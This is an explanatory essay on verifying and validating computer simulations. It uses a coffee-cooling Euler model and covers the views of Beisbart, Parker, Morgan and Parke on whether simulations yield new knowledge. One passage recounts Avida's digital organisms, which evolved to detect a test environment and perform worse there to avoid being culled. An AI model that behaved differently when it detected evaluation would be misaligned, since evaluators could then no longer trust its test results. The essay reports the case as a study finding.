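# When simulation results count as new knowledge: verification, validation and the testing of AI systems in simulated environments

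## What do verification and validation each check?

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, how a model of something behaves. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists pioneered the technique just after the Second World War, and it is now routine in engineering, climate science, economics, epidemiology and many other fields. The *target system* is what the modeller wants to learn about, such as a severe storm or a reactor during an accident. A *real instance* is an actual case of the target system that somebody can observe or measure. Simulation is most useful when real instances are scarce, dangerous or out of reach, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether to trust the output.

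Verification checks whether the computer has correctly calculated what the model implies, and validation checks whether the model resembles its target closely enough for its intended use. The two words are nearly synonyms in ordinary English, and Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, admits that the choice of which word went with which check was originally arbitrary. A slogan that Roache took from Boehm and Blottner is an easy way to remember the difference: verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations".

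The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* distinguishes a narrow sense of "simulation", a single run of a program, from a broad sense, the whole process of choosing a model, coding it, running it and drawing conclusions from the output. The whole process is a *simulation study*. Questions about knowledge are nearly always about the study, since a single run only produces numbers.

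### A cup of coffee

Simulating a cup of coffee as it cools is a standard beginner's exercise. A University of Cambridge computing course gives students a short program for the problem and asks them to investigate. The model is Newton's law of cooling, in which the coffee cools faster the hotter it is compared with the room.

Take a cup that starts 60 degrees above room temperature. Write *x* for this excess temperature and *t* for the time in minutes, and suppose that *x* falls at a rate of 0.1 per minute times its present value:

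d*x*/d*t* = −0.1*x*, with *x*(0) = 60

This equation has an exact solution, *x*(*t*) = 60*e*^(−0.1*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. After ten minutes the excess is 60 divided by *e*, or 22.07 degrees.

A step-by-step program makes no use of that solution. The simplest kind, which follows what mathematicians call Euler's method, chops time into short intervals and treats the rate of cooling as constant within each. For an interval of *h* minutes the recipe is

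new *x* = old *x* − 0.1 × *h* × old *x*

With one-minute intervals, the program subtracts a tenth of the current excess at each step. The excess falls from 60 to 54, then 48.6, then 43.74, and reaches 20.92 after ten steps. The exact answer was 22.07, so the simulated coffee is a little over a degree too cool. This happens because the program applies the rate from the start of each minute to the whole minute, while in the equation the rate falls continuously. Shorter intervals reduce the error.

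The coffee cup is a useful example because the problem can be solved exactly without a program, so the program's answer can be compared with the right one. Modellers usually turn to simulation, though, because nobody can write down an exact solution to their equations.

### The chain from target to claim

Even this toy example has several steps between the coffee and a statement about it. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, describes a short version of the chain: a "problem entity" (the target system), a conceptual model of it, a computerized version of that model, and inferences that lead back to the problem entity. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in the Sandia National Laboratories report *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, add a mathematical model between the conceptual model and the computerized one. The extra stage is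 useful because numerical error enters when a programmer turns smooth equations into arithmetic.

| Stage | In the coffee example | Check that covers the step |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | One particular cup, cooling on a desk | |
| Conceptual model | Heat leaves faster when the coffee is hotter; ignore evaporation and draughts | Validation: are these assumptions reasonable? |
| Equations or rules | d*x*/d*t* = −0.1*x*, starting at 60 | Validation: do they describe this cup? |
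| Algorithm | Each minute, subtract a tenth of the current excess | Solution verification |
| Code | A few lines that carry out the subtraction | Code verification |
| Run | Ten passes through those lines on one computer | Code verification |
| Numbers | 20.92 degrees at ten minutes | Solution verification: how far from 22.07? |
| Claim about the world | "This cup will be about 21 degrees above the room in ten minutes" | Validation: what does a thermometer show? |

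Some models use rules instead of equations. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, simulated residents of a chessboard move whenever too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The program has no smooth equation to approximate, so solution verification is limited to smaller matters, such as whether the modeller ran the program enough times to average out chance. The other checks apply just as they do to models with equations.

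### Two kinds of verification

Suppose the programmer types 0.01 where the model has 0.1. The program will run happily and report an excess of 54.3 degrees after ten minutes. This is a coding mistake, and *code verification* is the business of showing that a program carries out its intended algorithm without such mistakes. (How anyone shows this for a program too long to read is a subject of its own.)

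Even if the code is flawless, its answer is still 20.92, while the equation's answer is 22.07. *Solution verification* means estimating how far the computed numbers lie from the true solution of the model's equations. Roache, who calls it the verification of calculations, complains that buyers of commercial software tend to skip it because they assume that a good code excuses them from the tedious work of estimating the error in each new problem. Salespeople sometimes encourage this assumption. But a proof that a method is accurate in general gives no error estimate for a particular calculation. The coffee program is equally correct with one-minute and five-minute steps, yet with five-minute steps it calculates an excess of 15 degrees.

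Official definitions of verification differ in whether they mention numerical error. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) does not mention it, defining verification as determining that a model and its data accurately represent "the developer's conceptual description and specifications". The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' definition also covers "the solution to the model". Oberkampf and Trucano recount that older definitions, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers first published in 1984, fell out of favour in the defence and fluid dynamics communities, partly because they did not directly address numerical algorithms or comparison with the real world.

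No kind of verification involves measuring the coffee, so a programmer could complete all of it even for a model of something that does not exist.

### Validation is for a purpose

*Validation* means checking, against real instances, that a model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose. Serious definitions include this purpose. Sargent requires "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application". The Department of Defense asks how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use", and it requires a written description of that use that covers the class of problems, how the user will apply the model, and the kind of output. It also separates validation from accreditation, the official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

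A model can therefore be valid for one question and invalid for another. Someone checking whether the coffee will still be warm in ten minutes can accept an error of three degrees, but a physicist using the same cooling curve to work out the heat loss through the cup wall probably cannot. For this reason, Sargent says validity should be determined separately for each question the model is meant to answer, and the acceptable error should be set before development starts or very soon after. Otherwise, a modeller who has already seen an error of four degrees will find it easy to decide that five is acceptable.

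Whether a model is valid depends on the conditions as much as on the question. A model's *domain of application* is the range of conditions and questions for which the modeller means to use its results. Newton's law is only approximate when warm air rises off the cup, because that flow speeds up as the temperature difference grows. A model that does well for lukewarm coffee may therefore do badly for coffee just off the boil. Under Sargent's rule, a model is invalid for its domain if it is not accurate enough under any one set of conditions in that domain. Success under many sets of conditions does not guarantee success under the rest.

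Roache concludes that one can validate a calculation, or a range of calculations, made with a code, but not the code itself. His example is a program that treats air as incompressible. That assumption is fine for slow flows but absurd for a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound. If someone runs the program on the re-entry vehicle, the results will be wrong even though the code is correct.

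In a well-known objection to this vocabulary, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 1994 that verifying or validating a numerical model of a natural system is impossible, because natural systems are never closed and more than one model can produce the same results. They also worried that the word "valid", which properly belongs to logical arguments, would make people overconfident. Roache scathingly accused them of having no intuitive grasp of error tolerance or range of applicability. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) gave a politer and more persuasive response in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*. They point out that statisticians have known for decades that no test proves a hypothesis true, but that a model can still gain trust by passing repeated tests. That seems right about the practice, but the worry about overconfidence still holds, because "validated" so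 often appears without the purpose and tolerance that give it a meaning.

Even careful engineers use "validation" for different amounts of work. Oberkampf and Trucano separate three jobs: measuring how well the model agrees with experiments, extending the model from the experimental conditions to the conditions of use, and deciding whether the accuracy expected there is good enough. In the aeronautics institute's guide, "validation" means only the first job, but in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' guide it covers all three. A modeller who has checked the coffee program against cups in a warm kitchen, and wants to use it for a cup in a cold car, has finished validating it under the first guide but still has two jobs left under the second.

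Validation checks whether a model is accurate, not whether the system it represents performs well. Oberkampf and Trucano caution that an accurate model of a power plant component may correctly show that the component fails its safety requirements.

### Calibration

The value 0.1 depends on the cup and does not come from Newton's law. A short cooling program from Clark University requires the user to enter a value. The natural way to find it is to put a thermometer in the coffee and try different values until the output follows the readings. This is *calibration*, the adjustment of a model's parameters until its output fits known data. Calibration is legitimate, but it is not validation. The modeller chose the value because it made the output agree with those readings, so the agreement is no evidence that the model will get anything else right.

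Calibration can also hide mistakes. Suppose a real cup obeys the equation exactly and is at 22.07 degrees after ten minutes. The one-minute program gives 20.92, so the modeller lowers the constant to about 0.095, which brings the output to 22.07. That constant is wrong for this cup, and it works only because it compensates for the error from the one-minute steps. If the modeller later switches to very short steps, which should improve the result, the output rises to 23.2.

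Oberkampf and Trucano describe analysts who, when a simulation disagrees with experimental data, tune its parameters until the disagreement goes away. They accept this as practical when the next prediction will closely resemble the old experiments, but insist that it cannot replace verification and validation. They call knowing the right answer in advance "extremely seductive, even to a saint", so the simulation should be tested against data that played no part in the tuning, and preferably data the analyst has not seen.

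### Keeping the checks apart

Roache wants verification finished before anyone compares output with experiments. The main reason, given by Oberkampf and Trucano, is that errors can cancel. Suppose a different cup, which loses extra heat by evaporation, is at 20.9 degrees after ten minutes. The one-minute program gives 20.92, so a modeller who began by comparing it with the measurement would have no reason to look further. But the equation itself gives 22.07. The model leaves out evaporation, the coarse steps exaggerate the cooling, and the two errors nearly cancel. Halving the step gives 21.51, so a more accurate calculation agrees less well with the measurement.

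A failed test is also ambiguous. If the thermometer shows 30 degrees, the fault may lie in the code or in the model, and we can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, thinks this problem is typical of complex simulations because of their *epistemic opacity*, which means that nobody can follow all the steps that justify the result. He recommends leaving verified models unchanged during validation and simulating the same target with two or more different models.

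The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that verification and validation can ever be cleanly separated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, scientists often choose equations that a computer can handle over ones that describe the target better, and sometimes choose equations because they offset known numerical errors. In such cases there is no independent set of "right equations" to validate, and the credibility of the result rests on the model and the method of calculation together. Winsberg does not deny that the distinction is useful. His objection is strong for the large atmospheric models that prompted some of this discussion, but much weaker for the coffee cup, where anyone can compare 20.92 with 22.07 before taking any measurements.

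Both checks also apply when developers test an AI system in an artificial environment of made-up files, websites or users, because the environment is a program that stands in for the real setting. Someone has to verify that the environment and its scoring work as intended, and someone has to validate the results by checking whether the AI system behaves similarly enough in real use.

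## Can a program that only works out its own assumptions tell us anything new?

A thermometer in a cup of coffee gives a reading because the coffee has warmed it, whereas a program that simulates the coffee cooling has no contact with the coffee. Its output depends on a starting temperature, a cooling constant, a rule and some arithmetic, all supplied by people. Verification and validation can help us decide whether to trust the output, but they don't explain how we could learn anything new from it.

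Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in 1969 that a simulation can tell us something new even when we already know the correct premises, because it may still be very hard to discover what they imply. He was addressing the worry that a simulation is "no better than the assumptions built into it". On this view, nobody should rely on the result if the assumptions are wrong, and if they are right, the modeller seems to have had the answer all along.

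Scientists talk as though simulations teach them things. The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, quotes an astronomer's report that simulations "show" how the planets disturb test particles on circular orbits in most parts of the solar system, although nobody had put particles there and watched them.

### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart's explanation is that computer simulations are arguments. He adapts the idea from John Norton, who holds the same view of scientific thought experiments, such as Galileo's about falling bodies. Beisbart's view consists of two claims. The first, the *reconstruction thesis*, is that for every simulation there is an argument that justifies exactly as much as the simulation does. The second, the *practice thesis*, is that running the simulation amounts to going through that argument. Both claims are about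 a single run of a program, not a whole simulation study.

His main example is a piece of gum hanging from a ceiling by a thread. Gravity pulls it down, friction slows it, and somebody gives it a regular push. Write *φ* for the angle between the thread and the vertical. The model is

d²*φ*/d*t*² = −(*g*/*l*) sin *φ* − (*γ*/*m*) d*φ*/d*t* + (*f*₀/*ml*) cos *ωt*

The left side is the angular acceleration. On the right, the first term is the effect of gravity (*g* is its strength and *l* the length of the thread), the next is friction (*γ* is its strength and *m* the mass of the gum), and the last is the push, with strength *f*₀ and a frequency set by *ω*. For many values of these constants, nobody can write down a formula for the motion, and for some the model predicts chaotic behaviour. A program can still calculate the motion step by step with Euler's method, as in the coffee example, but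 it now has to update both the angle and the angular velocity, *v*. For a time step *h*, the argument is as follows.

- P1: At the start, the pendulum's angle is *φ*₀.
- P2: At the start, its angular velocity is *v*₀.
- P3: At the end of each step, the angle is the old angle plus *h* times the old angular velocity.
- P4: At the end of each step, the angular velocity is the old one plus *h* times the acceleration that the equation gives for the old angle, old velocity and old time.
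- Conclusion: At the end of the successive steps, the angles are *φ*₁, *φ*₂ and so on, and the angular velocities are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on.

Suppose the thread is one metre long and each step lasts a tenth of a second. The gum starts at rest at 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, and the push initially adds 1 to the acceleration. The angle after one step is still 0.2 by P3, because the starting velocity was zero. The velocity after that step is 0.1 × (1 − 9.8 × sin 0.2) by P4, or about −0.095 radians per second. Applying P3 again gives an angle of 0.1905 after two steps. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept these figures, so the argument is deductively valid.

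The thesis is less trivial than it looks, because a program is a list of commands, and a command can't support a conclusion as a premise can. Beisbart therefore turns the commands into statements about the target system. The input becomes premises about the system's initial state, the algorithm becomes the premise that the system changes *as if* somebody were applying the algorithm to its properties, and the output becomes the conclusion. This method works for a large class of programs that always give the same output for the same input. Beisbart thinks it can be extended to programs that use random numbers, but leaves that for later work.

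### Why the conclusion has to say "approximately"

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a machine that adds 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰. Over thousands of steps, such rounding errors can make the printed numbers differ from those that P1 to P4 imply.

Suppose the premises imply an angle of exactly 0.19053 and the machine prints 0.19052. The premises contradict the statement "the angle is 0.19052", so they give it no support, even though the error is small.

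The premises could be rewritten to describe the machine's addition, in which the order of adding can change the total, but this would require knowing exactly how the machine carries out the program, which working scientists usually don't. Beisbart prefers to weaken the conclusion to the claim that the angles are *approximately* the printed values. P1 to P4 support that claim if the rounding error is small. The output doesn't show how large the error is, and scientists can often only estimate it, so they need some solution verification even to state their result.

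Step size can cause error too. It, rather than rounding, made the coffee program's answer of 20.92 degrees over a degree too low. The argument for 20.92 is valid, but it assumes that the coffee cools at a constant rate for a whole minute, which nobody believes. Nobody believes premises P3 and P4 of the pendulum argument either. Beisbart considers replacing these premises with the original equation and widening the margin of error to cover the step size as well. He decides against it because he regards the move from the step-by-step recipe to the equation as a further inference, which the scientist makes after the run. He also admits that the choice depends on one's purposes. The choice seems a matter of bookkeeping, as long as somebody accounts for both errors.

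Some simulations have premises that are much further from the truth. Cosmologists simulate the clumping of matter in the universe using particles that they know do not exist. Beisbart suggests two ways of handling this. One is to assume only that matter is distributed as if such particles had produced the distribution. The other is to make the argument about a model universe and add a separate inference from the model to the real one. Both preserve the thesis, but most of the difficulty is now in justifying the "as if" premise or the extra inference. Beisbart acknowledges that his reconstruction does not explain why the universe should behave as if it contained those particles, and that scientists have to justify that assumption by validation.

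A run on its own therefore shows only that the conclusion holds if the premises do. Scientists with good reason to accept the premises can assert the conclusion itself. This makes Simon's remark more exact, since the conclusion is only as good as the premises. But people do learn things by reasoning from what they already know. For example, knowing the rules of arithmetic does not mean knowing the product of every pair of numbers.

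The practice thesis is harder to believe, because nobody thinks through millions of additions while a program runs. Beisbart defends it without assuming that computers have minds. He relies on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *extended mind hypothesis*, the idea that a person and a tool can form a single thinking system. When Peter uses a pocket calculator to multiply 134 by 4.5, the thinking takes place in Peter and the calculator together. In a simulation, the scientist gives the numbers their meaning and endorses the rules, and the machine applies them. Beisbart acknowledges complications, such as computers that carry out many steps at once and scientists who have false beliefs about their own programs. He allows that the thesis may be true only if we stretch the notion of reasoning a bit.

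Readers who find the extended mind far-fetched can give up the practice thesis and keep most of the argument, because the reconstruction thesis identifies what has to be true for a result to be justified.

### Evidence that other evidence exists

On Beisbart's account, a simulation draws out the consequences of prior knowledge. But that knowledge may not be the user's own. Someone who looks up tomorrow's weather, for example, supplied none of the equations or measurements behind the forecast. Wendy Parker (2020) builds a different account around people in this position in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*.

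Parker begins by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. Drops of water on the office window are *first-order evidence* that it is raining, because they bear directly on the question. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about other evidence. When a pathologist tells a patient that a tumour is benign, the patient learns that there is medical evidence for this, perhaps without knowing what it is or how to read it. If the pathologist is reliable, the patient also has good reason to believe the tumour is benign.

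Parker thinks simulation results usually resemble the pathologist's statement. A weather forecast starts from recent observations of the atmosphere and applies equations that describe how the atmosphere changes. Those observations are already evidence about tomorrow's weather, for anyone able to interpret them. A forecast of 22 °C is a sign that the observations support a temperature of about 22 °C.

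For this to work, the forecasting system has to be reliable. Parker calls a simulation system reliable for a given range of uses to the extent that most of the results it would produce there are accurate enough. The output of a reliable system is evidence on two different philosophical accounts. On the first, a fact is evidence for a claim if it is likely when the claim is true and unlikely when the claim is false, whether or not anybody knows this. On the second, the Bayesian account, a fact is evidence for a particular person if learning it justifies that person in assigning the claim a higher probability. For simulation output to meet this condition, the person must also be confident that the system is reliable.

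Parker then gives a strict definition of *genuinely new knowledge*. When someone comes to know a claim from evidence, that knowledge is genuinely new if their earlier knowledge did not already warrant the claim. Parker assumes that people's knowledge already warrants everything that follows from it logically or mathematically, whether or not they have noticed. For example, a man who knows that he is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 75.5 kilograms, and that body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, gains no genuinely new knowledge when he works out that his index is 23.3.

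Jane, an imaginary layperson in Parker's paper, passes this test. On a website that compares forecasts, she finds that one system nearly always predicts the next day's temperature where she lives to within a few degrees. The system then forecasts 22 °C for tomorrow. Nothing Jane already knew implied that it would be around 22 °C, so if she comes to know this from the forecast, her knowledge is genuinely new. Parker's second character, Sam, also learns something genuinely new, despite being a trained meteorologist. Sam helps to issue heat warnings and sees a forecast of 41 °C in two days' time. Sam understands much of the theory, but not all the specialised work on clouds and rain that went into the model, and may not have seen the recent observations.

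Parker gives an example, based on a real 2016 study by Batygin and Brown, in which an astrophysicist named Sarah wants to explain why a certain orbital measure tends to be close to zero for objects in the Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. She suspects that the gravity of an undiscovered planet is responsible. She writes down Newtonian equations that she has good reason to trust, and runs a few dozen simulations for each of several imaginary planets. For one choice of mass, distance and orbit, many of the runs produce the observed pattern, so she learns that such a planet would tend to cause it. Her equations already implied this, but she had not been aware of it, so by Parker's definition her knowledge is only "psychologically new".

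Sarah may also become more confident that the planet exists, although nobody has made a new observation. This is hard to explain on the standard Bayesian account, because she knew about the odd orbits before the simulation, and a fact she already regards as certain can no longer raise the probability of anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. One proposed solution is to count what she learned from the simulation, that the planet would explain the orbits, as the new evidence.

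Parker's definition has odd consequences. Jane gains genuinely new knowledge by reading a website, while Sarah, who has made a discovery, gains none. By the same standard, a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar axioms learns nothing genuinely new. Parker deliberately chose a demanding definition to show that simulations can satisfy even that, which is a fair reply to sceptics. But the definition measures how little a person knew at the start, regardless of the size of the discovery.

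The pathologist knew the tumour was benign before telling the patient, but perhaps nobody knew tomorrow's temperature before the forecast ran. A sceptic who says Jane is simply taking someone's word for it may therefore be wrong. Parker makes a related point about climate models and simulations of particle collisions. The relevant knowledge is spread over specialists in many fields, and perhaps none of them knows enough to warrant the result. If so, they could all gain new knowledge from the run. Only an imaginary scientist who held all of the community's knowledge in a coherent form would gain none. This is the most persuasive part of the account, because it applies to the experts as well as to their audience.

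First-order and higher-order evidence are not sharply distinct. A bathroom scale's reading of 60 kilograms seems to be first-order evidence of someone's weight, but it is also evidence that a plate inside the scale has moved, which is itself evidence of the weight. Parker concedes this and suggests that one could reserve the label "higher-order" for results that a person or machine has derived from other facts. Sums done with pencil and paper would then count too. Parker also thinks scientists may gain knowledge of the world from simulation relatively rarely, because they are so often unsure how reliable their simulations are.

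### Is running a simulation an experiment?

Some philosophers have suggested that the knowledge comes from the computer run itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked that physicists were doing many difficult experiments only to establish facts that ought to follow from theory. Once computers took over some of this work, it was natural to think of the runs as experiments too. Several philosophers, including S. D. Norton and Frederick Suppe, have held that simulations literally are experiments.

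Margaret Morrison bases her argument on what physicists already call experiments. Astrophysicists who study a star take some measurements through a telescope, but much of the work comes afterwards, when they put the values into a large theoretical model, vary the parameters and compare the outcomes. Hardly anyone would deny that they learn about the star this way. Simulation consists of much the same activities, so anyone who says it can't yield knowledge seems forced to say the same of a good deal of astrophysics and particle physics.

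Anouk Barberousse, Sara Franceschelli and Cyrille Imbert rejected the experimental explanation in 2009. They argued that the computer's physical nature is not what makes the result informative about the target, even though scientists do set up a physical machine, run it and read off what happens. Physicists study "dumb holes", fluids that flow so fast in one region that sound cannot escape from it, to learn about black holes, because the models of the two have the same mathematical form. A computer that simulates a black hole does not obey the black hole's equations in this way, and the same electrical states could just as well represent mortgage payments. As Beisbart reports the 2009 analysis, scientists interpret the machine's states as steps in a computation, then as values of variables, and finally as properties of the target. They can learn about the target only if the model behind this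 interpretation is good.

Beisbart agrees, and adds that an experiment has its power because somebody sets up or manipulates the system of interest and then observes it. A scientist who runs a simulation of a fluid neither manipulates nor observes the fluid. To draw conclusions about the fluid from the simulation, the scientist needs many assumptions about the fluid, and the argument view makes exactly these assumptions explicit.

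Morrison's comparison still usefully corrects the idea that experimenters simply look and see. But the astrophysicists' calculations are informative about a particular star because light from that star reached the telescope. The comparison also fits weather forecasts rather well, because they begin with measurements, whereas a simulation of an imaginary planet has none to begin with. In each case, the measurements and the model explain what the scientists learn, and calling the calculation an experiment does not make the result any better supported.

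### Three meanings of "new"

Much of the disagreement goes away once "new" has a fixed meaning. Knowledge may be new because the person did not believe it before or, in Parker's sense, because the person's earlier knowledge did not warrant it. It may also be new because even someone who had every observation made so far, and could work out everything that follows from them, would need a further observation to find it out.

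| What somebody learns | Not believed before | Not warranted before, for that person | Not contained in earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man works out that his body mass index is 23.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Sarah finds that an extra planet would tend to cause the odd orbits | Yes | No | No |
| Jane learns from a forecast that tomorrow will be about 22 °C | Yes | Yes | No |
| An astronomer spots a comet that nobody could have predicted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

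Beisbart claims only that the conclusion of an argument can be something we did not previously believe. He adds that anyone who wants a stronger sense of novelty should explain what it is. Parker has since done so, and has shown that simulations can meet this standard for people who don't already hold the relevant knowledge. Neither claims that a simulation can go beyond the evidence that went into it, and Parker says explicitly that simulation models provide only information already implicit in their assumptions.

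An apparent exception is a model built on a guess that no evidence supports but that happens to be right. Its output will go beyond all earlier evidence and will also be true. But nobody will *know* that it is true until someone compares it with the world, and the new evidence comes from that comparison.

Some experiments also produce only what earlier evidence already contained. The experiments von Neumann had in mind established facts that already followed from accepted theory, and physicists ran them because they could not do the mathematics. The results were new to the physicists in the same way that Sarah's result was new to her.

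### Surprise

Mary Morgan, who has written on the use of models and experiments in economics, argued in 2005 that simulations can surprise researchers, while experiments can also *confound* them. A model may surprise the economist who built it, but its behaviour can always be traced back to what the economist put in. People in a laboratory experiment are free to do something that the profession's theories cannot explain. The distinction matters because people who use simulations often say that the results surprised them, which can look like a sign of discovery.

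Emily Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, argues that the capacity to surprise does not set experiments apart from simulations. (Parke and Parker are different philosophers.) If surprise depended only on what researchers expect, the same study could be an experiment for one team and a simulation for another. Parke therefore looks for sources of surprise in the object of study and finds two: behaviour that emerges during the study, and hidden mechanisms that were there from the start.

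Unexpected behaviour is common in simulations. Parke's best example comes from Avida, a program in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for computing resources. The researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested a copy of each new mutant in a separate environment and killed the original if the mutation was beneficial. The population went on adapting anyway. The organisms had evolved a way to detect the inputs used in the test environment and performed worse there, which kept them alive. The researchers said the organisms had "evolved predator avoidance". Nobody had foreseen this result, even though people had written every rule in the program.

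Modellers fail to foresee a simulation's results for several ordinary reasons. They may be using someone else's program, or one that a large team wrote and no member fully understands. They may not know the low-level details of their own code. Even a modeller who knows all the rules and the starting state has to run the program to learn the later states.

Hidden mechanisms are a harder case for Parke. Her example from experimental science is the geneticist Barbara McClintock's discovery, in maize plants, that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. The nearest equivalent she offers from simulation is Sugarscape, in which simple agents on a grid move to the nearest cell with the most sugar and consume it. These rules produce migration patterns and unequal distributions of wealth that resemble those of real societies. Joshua Epstein, who created the model, says the surprise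 is that such simple rules are enough. Parke counts this as a hidden mechanism "of a sort", but it seems different from McClintock's. Genes move in maize whatever anyone assumes, while Sugarscape shows what its rules can produce without showing that any real society works that way. Parke herself grants that studies of material systems are arguably much better at uncovering mechanisms at the level of molecules, atoms or individuals, which concedes a good part of Morgan's argument.

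Adrian Currie's friendly amendment to Morgan narrows the disagreement further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Currie defines surprise by the progress it brings to knowledge rather than by researchers' feelings. He then distinguishes the kind of surprise that comes from bringing theory into contact with the world, and here experiments do differ from simulations. French and Murphy (2023), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, object that the contrast between surprising and confounding leaves too much out. Thought experiments and theoretical derivations can also productively upset what scientists believe, without any new observation. This seems right. If a derivation shows that two accepted theories contradict each other, physicists will have to rethink at least one of them, just as they would after a measurement that conflicted with a theory.

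Surprise is poor evidence that a result is true. The mistyped cooling constant in the coffee program also gave a surprising result that was wrong. Parke argues that surprise is valuable in exploratory research but cannot justify a conclusion. When scientists test a specific hypothesis, they use controls partly to prevent surprises.

### What each answer requires of verification and validation

Those who treat simulations as experiments need both verification and validation. If the computer is a kind of apparatus, someone has to check that it works (verification) and argue that what we learn from it holds for the target (validation). Laboratory experimenters have to make a similar argument whenever what they test differs from what they want to know about.

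Parker's account is more flexible. Jane has not checked the code or the equations, and she doesn't need to, because a long record of accurate forecasts tests the code, the equations and the weather data together. This record amounts to validation for one narrow purpose. It would not cover a different city or next year's climate, and it could hide errors that cancel out. Sarah has no record of predictions about undiscovered planets. She relies instead on verification, through her understanding of the numerical methods and her tests of the algorithm, and on independent reasons to think Newtonian physics is accurate enough for the outer solar system.

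On the argument view, validation has to show that the premises are true of the target, or near enough, and verification has to show that the printed numbers are close to what the premises imply. Beisbart set validation aside in 2012, remarking that it too consists largely of inferences, which could be added to the argument later. He also noted that these arguments are far too long for a person to survey. In this respect they resemble the computer-aided proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match.

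The argument's length matters because an argument normally convinces people who can follow it. In *Advancing knowledge through computer simulations?*, Beisbart (2017) later concludes that the inference alone is not enough for knowledge, and that there must also be reasons to believe the right sort of inference has taken place. Suppose two students download the same flawless cooling program. One compares its output with the exact solution for several cups and several step sizes, and the other trusts it because the website looks good. Both get 22.07 degrees by the same sound argument, but only the first student has much claim to know the answer. Beisbart points out that this requirement makes sense of verification, since checking a program that was correct all along would otherwise look like a waste of time.

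As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, Beisbart thinks that simulations are so complex, and depend on so many experts, that we may reasonably assume they work and trust them as we trust our senses or other people's testimony. Barberousse and Marion Vorms defend a similar position, in which trust in the experts, the methods and the mathematics carries over to the output. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado replied in 2019 that trust does not carry over so easily. We judge whether somebody is good at mathematics by whether they get sums right, not by whether mathematics itself is trustworthy. A large simulation also often combines parts that are new, or that nobody has combined before, so there is little reason to assume by default that it works. Symons and Alvarado have the stronger argument, at least for new programs. Each program needs its own evidence that it computes what it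 should, however good the experts and their methods are.

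## How can code be shown to compute what it should?

Programmers usually begin with the smallest parts of a program. A *unit test* runs one piece of code on an input whose correct output is already known. In the coffee program, a single one-minute step from an excess of 60 degrees must give 54, and a cup that starts at room temperature must stay there. The first test would catch someone typing 0.01 for 0.1, because the program would return 59.4. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, also recommends regression tests, which compare a program's output with that of earlier versions. They reveal accidental changes, but not mistakes that were there from the start.

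Many people also check code by asking whether its output seems reasonable. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, studied this habit in a coding task for applicants to research jobs at an international economic organisation. Applicants who made a simple mistake were randomly assigned to get either an expected or an unexpected result. They were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected, so mistakes that produce the expected answer are more likely to go unnoticed.

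Roy ranks four kinds of evidence about code. The weakest is an expert's opinion of the output. The next is measuring the error against an exact solution and judging whether it is small enough. A stronger test checks that the error shrinks as the steps get smaller, and the most demanding test checks that it shrinks at the expected rate.

### The rate at which the error shrinks

In the coffee model, the fraction of the excess heat left after ten minutes is exactly 1/*e*, or about 0.3679. In Euler's method, each step of length *h* adds an error roughly proportional to *h*². The number of steps is proportional to 1/*h*, so the total error is roughly proportional to *h*.

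For many numerical methods the error is close to *Ch*^*p* once *h* is small, where *C* is a constant and *p* is the *order of accuracy*. Euler's method has order 1, so halving the step should halve the error. With a second-order method, it should cut the error to a quarter. If two runs have errors *E*(coarse) and *E*(fine), and their steps differ by a factor *r*, the observed order is

*p* = ln(*E*(coarse) / *E*(fine)) / ln *r*

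The table gives the results of the correct coffee program and the errors of two faulty ones. A minus sign means the answer is too low.

| Step (minutes) | Correct program: fraction left | Correct program: error | Error with 0.099 typed for 0.1 | Error with one step too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3487 | −0.0192 | −0.0153 | +0.0195 |
| 0.5 | 0.3585 | −0.0094 | −0.0056 | +0.0095 |
| 0.25 | 0.3632 | −0.0046 | −0.0009 | +0.0047 |
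| 0.125 | 0.3656 | −0.0023 | +0.0014 | +0.0023 |

The correct program's error halves each time, and the observed orders are 1.03, 1.02 and 1.01. The program with the mistyped constant is harder to judge from a single run. With quarter-minute steps it is about five times as accurate as the correct program, because the two errors nearly cancel. But its observed order is 1.45 between the first two runs and 2.63 between the next two, and at the finest step the error changes sign and grows. The program approaches the solution of a different equation, for which the fraction left is 0.3716.

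The last column comes from a program that stops one step early, a very common mistake. Its error halves as it should, so it passes the order test. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan, in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, showed the same weakness in a test problem with a first-order method and a first-order coding error. They propose working out the leading part of the expected error as well as its order. For the coffee cup, the theory implies that the answer should be too low by about 0.0184*h*. The faulty program's answers are too high by about that much, which reveals the mistake.

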